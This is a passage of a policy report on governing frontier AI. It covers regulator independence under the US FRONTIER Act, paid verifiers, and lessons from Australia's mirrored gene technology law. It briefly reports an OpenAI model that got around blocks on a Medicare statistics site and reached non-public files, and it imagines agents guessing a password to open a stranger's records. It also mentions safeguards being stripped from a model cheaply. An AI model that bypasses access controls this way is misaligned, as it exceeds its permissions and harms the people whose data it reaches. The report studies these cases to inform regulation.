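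None of this required a change in the law, because the centre's independence rested on custom. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to give the centre a legal basis and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the same month would also have given it a legal basis, but the Commerce Secretary would have chosen its director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

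Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, leaves out the centre and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries, and that the bill creates this one in a single line among its definitions. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The July bill has neither provision. According to the US House of Representatives text, its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers.

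The bill limits the Under Secretary in some useful ways. Every regulation would have to go through public notice and comment, and one that raised the coverage thresholds could not take effect for at least 180 days. But an Under Secretary who wanted to please developers could still exempt some of them by raising the thresholds.

A revision published in November would reportedly put a Senate-confirmed official in charge. Senators could then question nominees in public about their ties to AI companies, which the July version would not have allowed. Confirmation would not stop the president from dismissing the official later. It can also take months, so if the main regulations were still due within 180 days, an acting head might have to write them.

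The emergency power to suspend a dangerous model is even more exposed to politics, because the Commerce Secretary would hold it. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These rules protect developers from a Secretary who acts too readily, but there is much less protection against one who does nothing. Congress would receive a copy of every order, but the summary does not mention notifying Congress when the Secretary rejects a warning. Requiring such notice would be a simple addition to the bill.

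### State offices and paid verifiers

The Supreme Court's ruling does not apply to state governments, so a state could protect the head of its AI office more firmly than Congress can. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws, have not done so. Incident reports there go to agencies whose heads the governor appoints. The states' attorneys general are more independent because voters elect them separately, though candidates may want donations from the technology industry.

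| Body | Who chooses it | Who can remove it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary in the July bill | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Congress, with no amount authorised |
| State agencies that receive reports | Governor, with the state senate's consent | Governor | The state; large developers share the cost in New York and Illinois |
| State attorneys general | Voters | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | The state |
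| Licensed verification organisations | The developer, from those with a licence | Under Secretary, by revoking the licence | The developer |

Private verifiers have the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the largest developers would need a licensed verification organisation, so a verifier might have two or three clients and could not easily afford to lose one. The bill tries to offset this by requiring organisations to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources before they get a licence. A verifier would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold a bad one. It would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's audit office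 would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a good reason to report problems, but only if someone finds out that it missed one. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could go for years without being caught, while losing a client would hurt it much sooner.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

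The Under Secretary could assign verifiers in the same way and collect their fees jointly from all the large developers. Rechecking their work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney, because two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Random assignment would still remove the temptation to please a client, which the bill's conflict-of-interest rules mostly leave in place.

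### Several enforcers or one

Supporters of state enforcement argue that if companies or politicians capture one regulator, another can still act. Events in 2026 give this some support. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary accord with AI companies on the 29th. Binding safeguards stalled in Congress. Meanwhile, Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state could bring that case without federal permission, whatever its merits.

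The main objection is that there aren't enough experts, especially at state salaries. The methods are also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in a blueprint for a federal framework relied on methods that don't exist yet. Fifty offices developing those methods separately would probably do worse than one good laboratory.

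Having more enforcers doesn't guarantee that any of them will act. Some Australian states cut back enforcement of pesticide rules while the national authority was reluctant to use its powers. Every state had a stake in the authority's work, but its problems became public through a Senate committee.

The two arguments mostly apply to different jobs. The shortage of experts is a reason to have one well-funded body test models. Suing a developer for missing a reporting deadline mainly takes lawyers, which every state already has, so letting several attorneys general do it costs little and needs hardly any technical staff.

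State attorneys general would be a safeguard only if a captured federal office couldn't stop them. Under the FRONTIER Act, that office could delay the rules that let attorneys general opt in, and federal lawyers could sue first and settle for a small penalty. Congress could give attorneys general the reports directly, and let a state's case continue if the federal one ended in a settlement far below the maximum penalty.

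States would also need a way to check the national body's tests, since an understated result would mislead all of them at once. Requiring the body to publish its results, with security details removed, would let outside researchers look for gaps. California, New York and Illinois could also jointly run a small technical office under an interstate compact. If the compact required a majority of member states to approve the appointment or removal of the office's director, the office would have roughly the protection that Australia gives its Gene Technology Regulator, and neither a president nor a single governor could dismiss the director.

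## Keeping the laws in step

Even a well-protected regulator has to enforce the law as it stands, and in a mirrored scheme that law can become outdated. Governments may be slow to amend the national text, and states that keep their own copies may be slow to adopt the changes. Australia's gene technology scheme has run for enough years to show how long each step takes.

### How long gene technology law takes to change

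When Taylor and colleagues reviewed Queensland's gene technology law in 2013, the state still had its own copy of the national rules. Reviewers of the national Act had found in 2011 that changing the national regulations could take up to 18 months. Queensland then needed at least six months to put matching amendments before its parliament, so a new rule could take two years or more to apply to a university in Brisbane.

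Some states took years to copy the national parliament's 2007 amendments to the Act. New South Wales and the Northern Territory updated their laws at the same time as the national parliament, and four other jurisdictions had caught up by 2011. Tasmania and Western Australia had passed legislation by then, but the national minister had not yet declared that it corresponded to the national Act, so both states' laws were outside the scheme for the time being. Tasmania started again with a new Act in 2012. Western Australia still had not copied the 2007 changes in 2013.

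The 2011 reviewers used the example of two researchers in one laboratory. One works for CSIRO, the national government's research agency, and comes under the national law, while the other works for a state agency and comes under the state's law. If the state hasn't yet adopted a national amendment, the two may need different kinds of approval for the same experiment. Grants that bring several institutions together make this more common.

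Differences between national and state rules can affect safety. In 2011 the national government tightened its rules on some retroviral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Work that organisations previously only had to report now needed a licence. Until a state copied the change, its own scientists could continue under the weaker rule. More often the national government relaxed its rules, and state researchers had to keep doing paperwork that their colleagues under national law no longer had to do. Taylor and colleagues found more confusion than harm, partly because the national law covered the vast majority of organisations working with modified organisms.

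A frontier AI law could produce the same result. If a company and West's university laboratory trained a model together while West still had the old 72-hour limit, the company's deadline for reporting the model's escape would fall two days before the university's.

However, most of the delay comes before the states have anything to copy. The third national review began in 2017 and made 27 recommendations. Ministers endorsed a new model of regulation in July 2021, set priorities for carrying it out in April 2023 and consulted on a draft Bill in late 2024, according to the Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting's *Priorities until December 2025*. They also postponed the fourth review by two years to finish acting on the third.

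Consultation on the new regulations closed in May 2026. According to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, officials then had to finish drafting the Bill, ministers had to endorse it, and the government had to introduce it into the national parliament. The regulations and a new set of rules would follow. Nearly five years after ministers chose the model, no parliament had received a Bill. The department has also proposed a 12-month commencement period, and the states that keep their own copies of the law will then have to amend them. The industry group CropLife Australia, in its *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001 Submission* (2026), counted more than eight and a half years, nine public consultations and "numerous missed deadlines".

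Federalism can't be the whole explanation, because modified organisms are contentious everywhere and a single legislature can also take years over them. New Zealand has one parliament, and CropLife Australia's newsletter *New Zealand outpacing Australia in gene technology reform* (2025) praised the country for developing and introducing a bill in 12 months, using the Australian review as a model. The newsletter forecast that field trials would be possible from the end of 2025, but the bill was still at its second reading in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026).

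### Queensland's five options

The Queensland reviewers looked for ways to shorten the last step and set out five options. They used the term "lock-step" for automatic adoption of every national change.

| Option | What happens when the national law changes | How Queensland could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A. Separate amendment | Queensland's law stays the same until its parliament amends it | By not passing the amendment |
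| B. Lock-step, as in New South Wales | Queensland's law changes on the same day | By passing an Act |
| C. Lock-step with tabling | As in B, and the government puts the change before parliament within, for example, 10 sitting days | By passing an Act, though parliament would know about the change |
| D. Lock-step with an opt-out | Queensland's law changes unless the state declines | By a decision of the government or parliament within, for example, 30 days |
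| E. Opt-in | Queensland's law changes at the same time, but only if the state agrees | By doing nothing |

If a state does nothing, its law stays uniform with the rest of the country under option D, but under option E it drifts away without anyone deciding that it should. Tasmania delayed over the chemicals register even though nobody there seems to have opposed it, which suggests that governments often do nothing for reasons unrelated to the policy. This is a strong argument for D if the aim is uniformity.

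Researchers and industry mostly wanted lock-step. The arguments against it were that the existing system had worked well and that Queensland would lose some autonomy. Taylor and colleagues also worried that a state that no longer had to draft its own amendments might cut its few gene technology staff. They thought Queensland needed those staff to oversee and support its biotechnology industry. A state would need such staff to make good use of an opt-out too, because they are the people most likely to notice a bad national amendment.

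The reviewers recommended that Queensland consider B or adopt another form of lock-step with safeguards. The government agreed with their key conclusions in April 2014, released a draft bill two years later and passed it in October 2016. *A new focus on genetically modified organisms in Queensland* (2017), a guide by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, explains the resulting Act, which combines C and D much as Tasmania's does. National changes apply automatically, but the state government must table them and can opt out of any of them by regulation. The review was meant to speed things up, but the Act did not begin until 1 March 2017, more than three years later.

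The state government can opt out of a national amendment by regulation, and the state's parliament can disallow that regulation. If the government accepts an amendment, parliament can refuse it only by passing an Act. The notes that accompanied the bill predicted that governments would rarely opt out, because state ministers would already have had their say on each amendment.

### Western Australia's objection

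The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee records that Western Australia generally refuses automatic adoption as a policy decision. The objection is that automatic adoption hands the state parliament's power to another parliament. If the state parliament applies a national law along with its future amendments, Western Australians can influence later changes to their state law only through the small share of national members they elect. Those changes could include ones that no state member would have voted for.

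In his submission to the Queensland review, Joe Smith, then the Gene Technology Regulator, gave the usual reply that the ministers' meeting must approve national amendments first. Under clause 40 of the governments' agreement, a government must normally send the others its proposed amendment at least a month before introducing it, and at least two-thirds of the nine governments, or six, must approve it.

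This is a good answer to the fear that the national government will act alone, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Three governments can be outvoted, and Western Australia could be one of them. Even if its minister votes in favour, that doesn't let the opposition ask questions and move amendments in public, as a vote in parliament would.

The committee's own compromise is a better reply. It lets a state's government update the state's copy by regulation, which the state's parliament can strike down. The power stays in the state, and making a regulation should be much quicker than passing a bill because it doesn't have to wait for space in the parliamentary timetable. The state's government would still have to act each time, so a busy or reluctant minister could delay the change.

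Opinion within Western Australia also varied. Greg Calcutt's 2012 review of the state's gene technology Act included the suggestion that Tasmania's move to lock-step made it a good time for Western Australia to do something similar.

### What the delay means for AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by METR staff, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(d/3.6) during a legislative delay of d months.

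| Delay | Where it comes from | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The least time Queensland needed for a matching bill | 1.7 | About 3-fold |
| 18 months | A slow change to Australia's national regulations | 5 | 32-fold |
| 24 months | Both delays, one after the other | 6.7 | About 100-fold |
| 36 months | The usual limit for a US state to adopt a federal radiation rule | 10 | About 1,000-fold |

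Suppose ministers agree on a rule when the best public models can do tasks that take a person two hours. A state that copies the text by hand would get the rule 24 months later, when the best public models could be doing tasks that take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If it were five months instead of 3.6, growth over 24 months would be about 28-fold. Nobody knows whether the present rate will last two years.

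Time horizons also mainly cover software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a model can reach a given time horizon while failing half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Its staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 32-fold longer time horizon also doesn't mean 32-fold greater danger. A model could become much better at long coding jobs without becoming more willing to deceive its developer, and a small improvement in one dangerous skill could matter more than a large improvement in ordinary programming.

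The calculation is still a reason for concern about rules that describe what models can do, but it is much less relevant to other rules. A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours makes as much sense for a model that works alone for a month as for one that works for an hour, though legislators may want a shorter limit. A statute that lists the tests a developer must run, or sets how large a model must be before the law applies, goes out of date much faster.

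### A threshold that aged

The best example is the threshold for counting as a frontier model, which the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all set at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Legislators have favored computing power as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used less computing power than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. He explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power involved. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, another of the company's founders clarified that the figure included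 the later stages of training. Legislators had meant the threshold to pick out the most capable models, but within a year of California's law taking effect, some of those models were below it.

This does not show that Anthropic falls outside the laws. Kaplan's statement covers only most of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, argued that it was consistent with the largest ones having used more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

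How a law counts computing power also matters. The federal bill counts the original training run plus any later substantial modification, and the state laws count later fine-tuning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Anthropic's figure as the computing power for a single training run. If a company builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, each run could be under 10^26 while the total that counts under the law is over it.

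A covered company must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it, but a model below the computing threshold doesn't count as one, even if it is better than last year's frontier model. A company whose models all stay below the threshold isn't covered at all. For example, a developer with $2 billion in revenue whose best model took 8 × 10^25 operations and matches its rivals would have no duty under any of the four texts to publish a safety framework or report an incident. Tests based on revenue or spending wouldn't change this, because they only distinguish among companies that have already crossed the computing threshold.

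Better algorithms explain most of the change. Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would now take 10^26. Cheaper chips, meanwhile, let more companies afford 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold could therefore come to cover modest developers while missing some leading ones. Legislators may need to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models and add another test to leave out harmless ones.

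Developers have begun to discuss a different measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects what the computing power achieved, so it captures gains from better algorithms that a count of operations misses. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to do things such as write code and solve science problems. A developer could make a model much more dangerous in that stage without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete system would need to address. Loss by itself would be a poor replacement for the legal threshold.

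### Faster ways to change the rules

A parliament can put lasting duties in the statute and leave the numbers and test methods to a form that is quicker to amend. Usually, it lets an agency set thresholds by rule. Australia's gene technology reform takes this approach. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation Paper Draft Gene Technology Amendment Bill* proposes letting regulations name further techniques and organisms that the law covers, and having the regulator write a new set of more detailed rules. CropLife Australia calls this flexibility "a two-edged sword" and objects that so much will be left to later instruments that companies still can't tell what the law will require of them.

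Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it helps when chips get cheaper and ordinary companies need to be exempted, but it does not address the problem shown in Anthropic's figures. Congress could let the agency move the threshold both ways within fixed limits, say from 10^25 to 10^27. The agency could then respond to better algorithms, but could not extend the law to every small developer or exempt the whole industry.

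Agency rules could also make mirrored laws diverge. If the agencies in California, New York and Illinois could each change the threshold, they might choose three different numbers. The legislatures could avoid this by adopting the number set by a single designated body. Western Australia's objection would then apply, though a state might mind less about giving up control over one number than over a whole Act.

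Deadlines can stop an agency from putting off its work. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three sets of rules: the minimum contents of a safety framework, the licensing of verification organisations, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is large enough to matter. At METR's rate, time horizons would roughly triple in that period, far less than the 32-fold growth during a slow Australian amendment. However, the sponsors' summary gives no deadline for later revising the rules or reviewing the threshold. Missing a deadline also needs to have consequences, such as letting existing state rules continue until the federal ones are ready.

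A law can also refer to a technical standard that an outside body maintains. If three states require developers to follow the current edition, a new edition changes all three laws on the same day, without a vote in any state. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring safety frameworks to incorporate widely accepted standards and best practices. However, voters can't remove a standards committee as they can a government that makes a bad regulation, and AI companies employ many of the people qualified to sit on one. A state could reduce the risk by having an official approve each new edition, though this would delay updates and might let the states' laws diverge. If the law names a fixed edition instead, each state must amend its law to adopt a newer one.

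A sunset date makes a provision expire unless legislators renew it. The FRONTIER Act uses short sunsets for emergency orders. Sunsets on the main duties are riskier in a mirrored scheme, because one state might renew its law while another let it lapse through neglect. Letting only the threshold expire would be safer. If legislators hadn't updated the number after two years, the law could fall back on a broader test, such as the revenue of any company that trains general-purpose models. Developers that disliked the broader test would have a reason to press for an update instead of resisting one.

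The gene technology agreement exempts emergency measures, such as a temporary authorisation for a modified vaccine, from the month's notice and the two-thirds vote. An AI agreement could similarly let ministers make a temporary change that binds every jurisdiction at once and expires after a year unless the parliaments adopt it. After the bad incident in the invented federation, ministers could cut the reporting limit from 72 hours to 24 within days. The new limit would bind West's university laboratory immediately, and West's parliament would have a year to debate it. If it rejected the change, the 72-hour limit would apply there again.

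## Testing a mirrored AI law on an Australian case

Australia is a good case for testing a mirrored AI law on paper. It already has mirrored national and state laws for gene technology, two legal scholars have proposed copying that scheme for AI, and the national government plans to legislate for frontier AI developers in early 2027.

### The proposal to copy gene technology law

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Developers would have decided for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, and those with high-risk systems would mostly have had to show that they had suitable internal processes. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff (2024) objected that nobody would oversee these decisions or be able to refuse a dangerous system.

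They wanted AI to have a regulator whose only job is protecting people and the environment, because most AI policy also tries to promote the industry. Expert committees would advise it on each risk, as they do for the Gene Technology Regulator, and the public would have a say before each release. Developers would need permission to release a system until that type of system had a record of doing no harm.

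Haris Yusoff's 2025 law review article, *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, develops the idea for health AI. It covers tools that diagnose disease, predict which patients will return to hospital or help to price health insurance. The article compares the gene technology Act with the European Union's AI Act, which had influenced the Australian proposals. The European law makes companies manage the risks of their own high-risk systems, whereas Australia's Gene Technology Regulator writes a risk management plan, typically 40 to 80 pages long, for each licensed organism. The gene technology Act is triggered by the use of a technique, whatever the result, and Yusoff thinks this broad trigger suits a technology whose risks nobody can yet specify.

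Yusoff also cites the Act as evidence that parliaments can legislate for a new technology in time. The original Act supports this claim, but the slow reforms since then do not.

A common objection is that AI is already too widely used for a regulator to approve every use. Powles and Yusoff reply that laboratories everywhere also use genetic methods, and that the gene technology regulator handles this by moving familiar work into exempt and low-risk classes. This argument is stronger than their claim that every dealing with gene technology needs approval, because exempt research doesn't need it. The regulator can examine risky work closely because it makes few individual decisions about the rest.

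### Existing law first

The Productivity Commission gave nearly the opposite advice in an August 2025 interim report, which said that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. Most of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud and discrimination, are already illegal, so the commission wanted the government to pause the guardrails until it had worked out where existing law fell short.

The government largely agreed. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws and regulators, according to *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on risk, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. For example, the medicines regulator continues to oversee AI in medical devices. A new AI Safety Institute tests models and advises regulators. The plan also mentions minor changes to consumer law, on which the government would consult the states. Australia's consumer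 law is an applied law, so relying on existing law means relying partly on a mirrored scheme.

By then a Senate committee had already recommended the opposite to the government. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) recommended a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI that would name general-purpose models as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) responded in April and compared AI to electricity and the internet.

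Existing law works best when someone in Australia uses AI to do something that a regulator already understands. It is weaker when a model does something its developer did not intend, because a hospital or consumer regulator has no power to inspect how a company in California trains its models. Andrew Charlton, a minister in the industry portfolio, similarly distinguishes everyday harms, such as unexplained automated decisions, from a "second horizon" of frontier risks. Yusoff's examples are mostly everyday harms, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with frontier risks.

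### The position at the end of 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the national authorities until September.

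On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. Developers would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- keep up with the standards as they change

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

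There is no bill yet. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that the government has not settled the thresholds, and that companies which use AI without developing frontier models are not the main target. A joint parliamentary committee published more than 40 recommendations in November, none of which is law, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In October it had also suggested placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, so the industry may not resist that duty much.

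The national government is working with the states mainly on data centres. In August the prime minister and the state and territory leaders agreed to develop consistent mandatory standards for data centres' use of energy, water and land. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) promises that national legislation will "complement, not duplicate" the states' planning approvals. In September the prime minister's department published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the paper covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models. No government appears to have proposed state Acts to match those safety conditions.

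### A draft law

The hypothetical law below takes its duties for developers from the November announcement and its structure from the gene technology scheme. Clauses 2 and 3 go beyond the announcement.

1. The national Act puts the six duties on anyone who trains a frontier model in Australia or offers one to people there, including from overseas.
2. Anyone who modifies a frontier model must first assess whether the change could add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard. If it could, they must notify the regulator before going ahead.
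3. Anyone who runs AI agents built on a frontier model must be able to stop them.
4. Everyone with a duty under the Act must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Unauthorised access to a computer system counts even if nobody is hurt.
5. One regulator administers the law everywhere, with the same protection from ministers as the Gene Technology Regulator.
6. Each state passes a short Act that applies the national text, as amended, to everyone the state can regulate. The state can opt out of an amendment, and its own prosecutors can bring cases alongside the national ones.

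The table shows how it would apply to four actors in West, one of the two states in the invented federation.

| Actor | Which law applies | Who enforces it | What a missing state Act would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas developer with users in West | National Act | The regulator and national prosecutors | Nothing |
| University modifying an open-weight model | National Act if the university is a trading corporation; state Act either way | The regulator, with state or national prosecutors | Laboratory work, if the university is not a trading corporation |
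| State health department | State Act | The regulator, mainly through directions | The department's own use of AI |
| Sole trader running AI agents | Probably the national Act for online work; state Act for everything | The regulator and state officers | Work that no national power covers |

Suppose the overseas developer is a Californian company that sells access to its model in West but has no Australian office. It is a foreign corporation, so the corporations power covers it and a state Act would add nothing. If its model broke into another Medicare website, clause 4 would require a report within 72 hours of the company finding out. California's law probably wouldn't require one, because nobody was hurt.

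Collecting a fine could be difficult, because courts in one country generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The regulator would need some hold over the company within Australia, such as the power to stop it selling there or bar it from government contracts.

The university has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run or change because its developer has published the weights. University researchers train the model further on virology papers to help with vaccine design. They use far too little computing power to cross the threshold in the American state laws, so the university would not be a frontier developer under a copy of those laws. Clause 2 therefore covers modification separately. If West had no Act, the regulator might have to prove in court that the university was a trading corporation before it could inspect the laboratory. The power over communications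 might help once the researchers published the new model online, but by then an inspection would be too late to prevent its release.

The university could handle most of this work itself. More than 200 Australian institutions have biosafety committees that assess low-risk genetic work, and each committee must have at least one member from outside the institution, as Yusoff explains. An equivalent committee could check proposed changes to AI models and send the doubtful ones to the regulator.

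The health department uses AI agents to decide the order in which patients have surgery. National law can regulate the company that supplies the system, and the medicines regulator would oversee any part that counts as a medical device. But telling a state department how to run its hospitals could interfere with the state's capacity to govern, which the constitution protects. Without a state Act, this law would not require the department to be able to stop the agents. If they started putting urgent cases last, the regulator might learn of it only through the supplier.

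This is the largest gap of the four, and the one West's government has the least incentive to close, because it would be regulating itself. Copying the gene technology Act would also mean that nobody could prosecute the department. West could partly make up for this by letting the regulator report directly to the state parliament when a department ignores a direction.

The sole trader is a bookkeeper whose agents log in to clients' accounts. One agent guesses a password and opens a stranger's records. The corporations power doesn't cover sole traders, and the communications power might not cover agents that work online. The national Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less, so it might not help the stranger either. A state Act would remove the doubt about who is covered. The regulator still wouldn't have enough staff to watch every bookkeeper, so in practice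 state police or consumer officers would act on complaints.

The model's developer could do more about the bookkeeper than any regulator could, because it can suspend an account as soon as someone reports the problem. The developer can't do this if the bookkeeper runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

A state Act would add little without clauses 2 and 3, so if the national government legislates only for developers, as it has announced, it could reasonably do so alone.

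### How AI models differ from modified organisms

The Gene Technology Act's ban on importing a GMO without authorisation would be hard to enforce if applied to AI. Officers can inspect a modified seed at a port or airport, but a model's weights can be downloaded, and most users never receive a copy because they send their questions to a computer overseas. The regulator could still control the companies that sell access to Australians, since they need customers and payments in Australia.

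Companies that want to sell modified cotton seed to Australian farmers need permission to grow the crop in Australia, so the regulator can set conditions before planting. Frontier developers, however, train and test their models abroad. If Australia refused a licence, the company could still train the model and sell it elsewhere, and the model could still reach Australian websites. A licensing scheme might therefore not have prevented the Medicare incident. For now, the AI Safety Institute collaborates with frontier developers through memorandums of understanding, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Australia also takes part in joint tests with other countries, and a regulator may learn more from these than from an application form.

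A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can withdraw a faulty model in minutes, much faster than a crop can be removed from farms. Once it has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in regulation. Gene technology law treats a release into the open environment differently from contained work. An AI law could likewise require a licence to publish the weights of a frontier model but not to offer it as an online service. Australia could enforce that requirement against West's university, but not against a Chinese laboratory whose weights Australians download.

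Licensing each new model would also be too slow. The gene technology regulations allow 90 working days for a decision on contained work and up to 255 for a release. At the rate METR reports, time horizons would grow about tenfold over the longer period, which is nearly a year. The number of decisions is less of a problem, since there are only a handful of frontier developers. An AI regulator could instead license the developer, checking its security and testing methods once and then requiring notice of each model before release. But to refuse a particular model, the regulator would have to act quickly, using tests that may not yet be reliable.

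Exemptions are also harder for AI, which weakens Powles and Yusoff's reply. A biologist can usually tell in advance whether an experiment uses one of the well-understood organisms on the exempt list. The effect of a change to an AI model may be unclear until someone tests it, and small changes can matter. In 2023 researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The regulator could exempt changes by purpose, such as adapting a model to a company's documents, but people could describe a harmful change the same way.

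### What transfers

The parts of the gene technology scheme that join national and state law would work for AI with few changes, because they don't depend on the technology being regulated. West could apply the national text, let the national regulator administer it and protect developers from double punishment. Independent decisions on individual cases and published risk assessments would also work for AI, though the regulator would have to leave out of the assessments any details that could help an attacker.

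Yusoff's point about triggers is also useful, because a law that applies to every general-purpose model and then exempts the harmless ones would still cover a leading model that falls below the American computing threshold. If the regulator were slow to grant exemptions, some harmless models would face unnecessary duties, whereas an outdated fixed threshold would leave dangerous models uncovered. The better choice depends on how burdensome the basic duties are. A short notice and a duty to report incidents would be light enough to impose broadly, but an independent evaluation would not.

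The Gene Technology Regulator has a single mission and can't weigh a crop's profits against its risks. A single mission would be worth copying for AI, though the government has not settled on one and says its AI rules are meant to attract investment as well as build trust. Applying the gene regulator's rule strictly to AI could be too cautious, because delaying a model might also delay a medical discovery or a fix for a security flaw. Ministers could weigh those benefits when they set the general standards, leaving the regulator to judge whether a developer has met them.

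The general ban on unauthorised activity transfers least well. Australia could apply it to publishing model weights from within the country and to training the largest models there. For an overseas model that Australians use online, fast reporting and a power to suspend sales would probably achieve more than a licence that takes months.

### If the developers were based there

A federation that is home to frontier developers, such as the United States, could do more. Its regulator could send inspectors before training began, require a test before a company used a model internally, and get a court to stop a release. These powers would make a licence enforceable, but a delay or mistake would affect users around the world. The state where a developer had its offices could send officers quickly in an emergency. That state should not decide alone whether to license the model, since people everywhere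 would bear the risk.

Australia may come to resemble such a federation a little. Companies including Anthropic have sought to invest in data centres there, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the parliamentary committee supports frontier training in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it. The committee had also advised that companies should give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them there.

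The regulator has leverage over a data centre, as it does over a cotton field, because the data centre stands on Australian land and needs Australian power. The states control most planning decisions, so under matching laws each state could refuse to let a data centre begin frontier training until the national regulator had approved the developer's security. This would work only while companies wanted the site badly enough to accept the conditions, and a state competing for the investment would be tempted to drop the requirement. The national Act should therefore impose the same condition directly on the developer.
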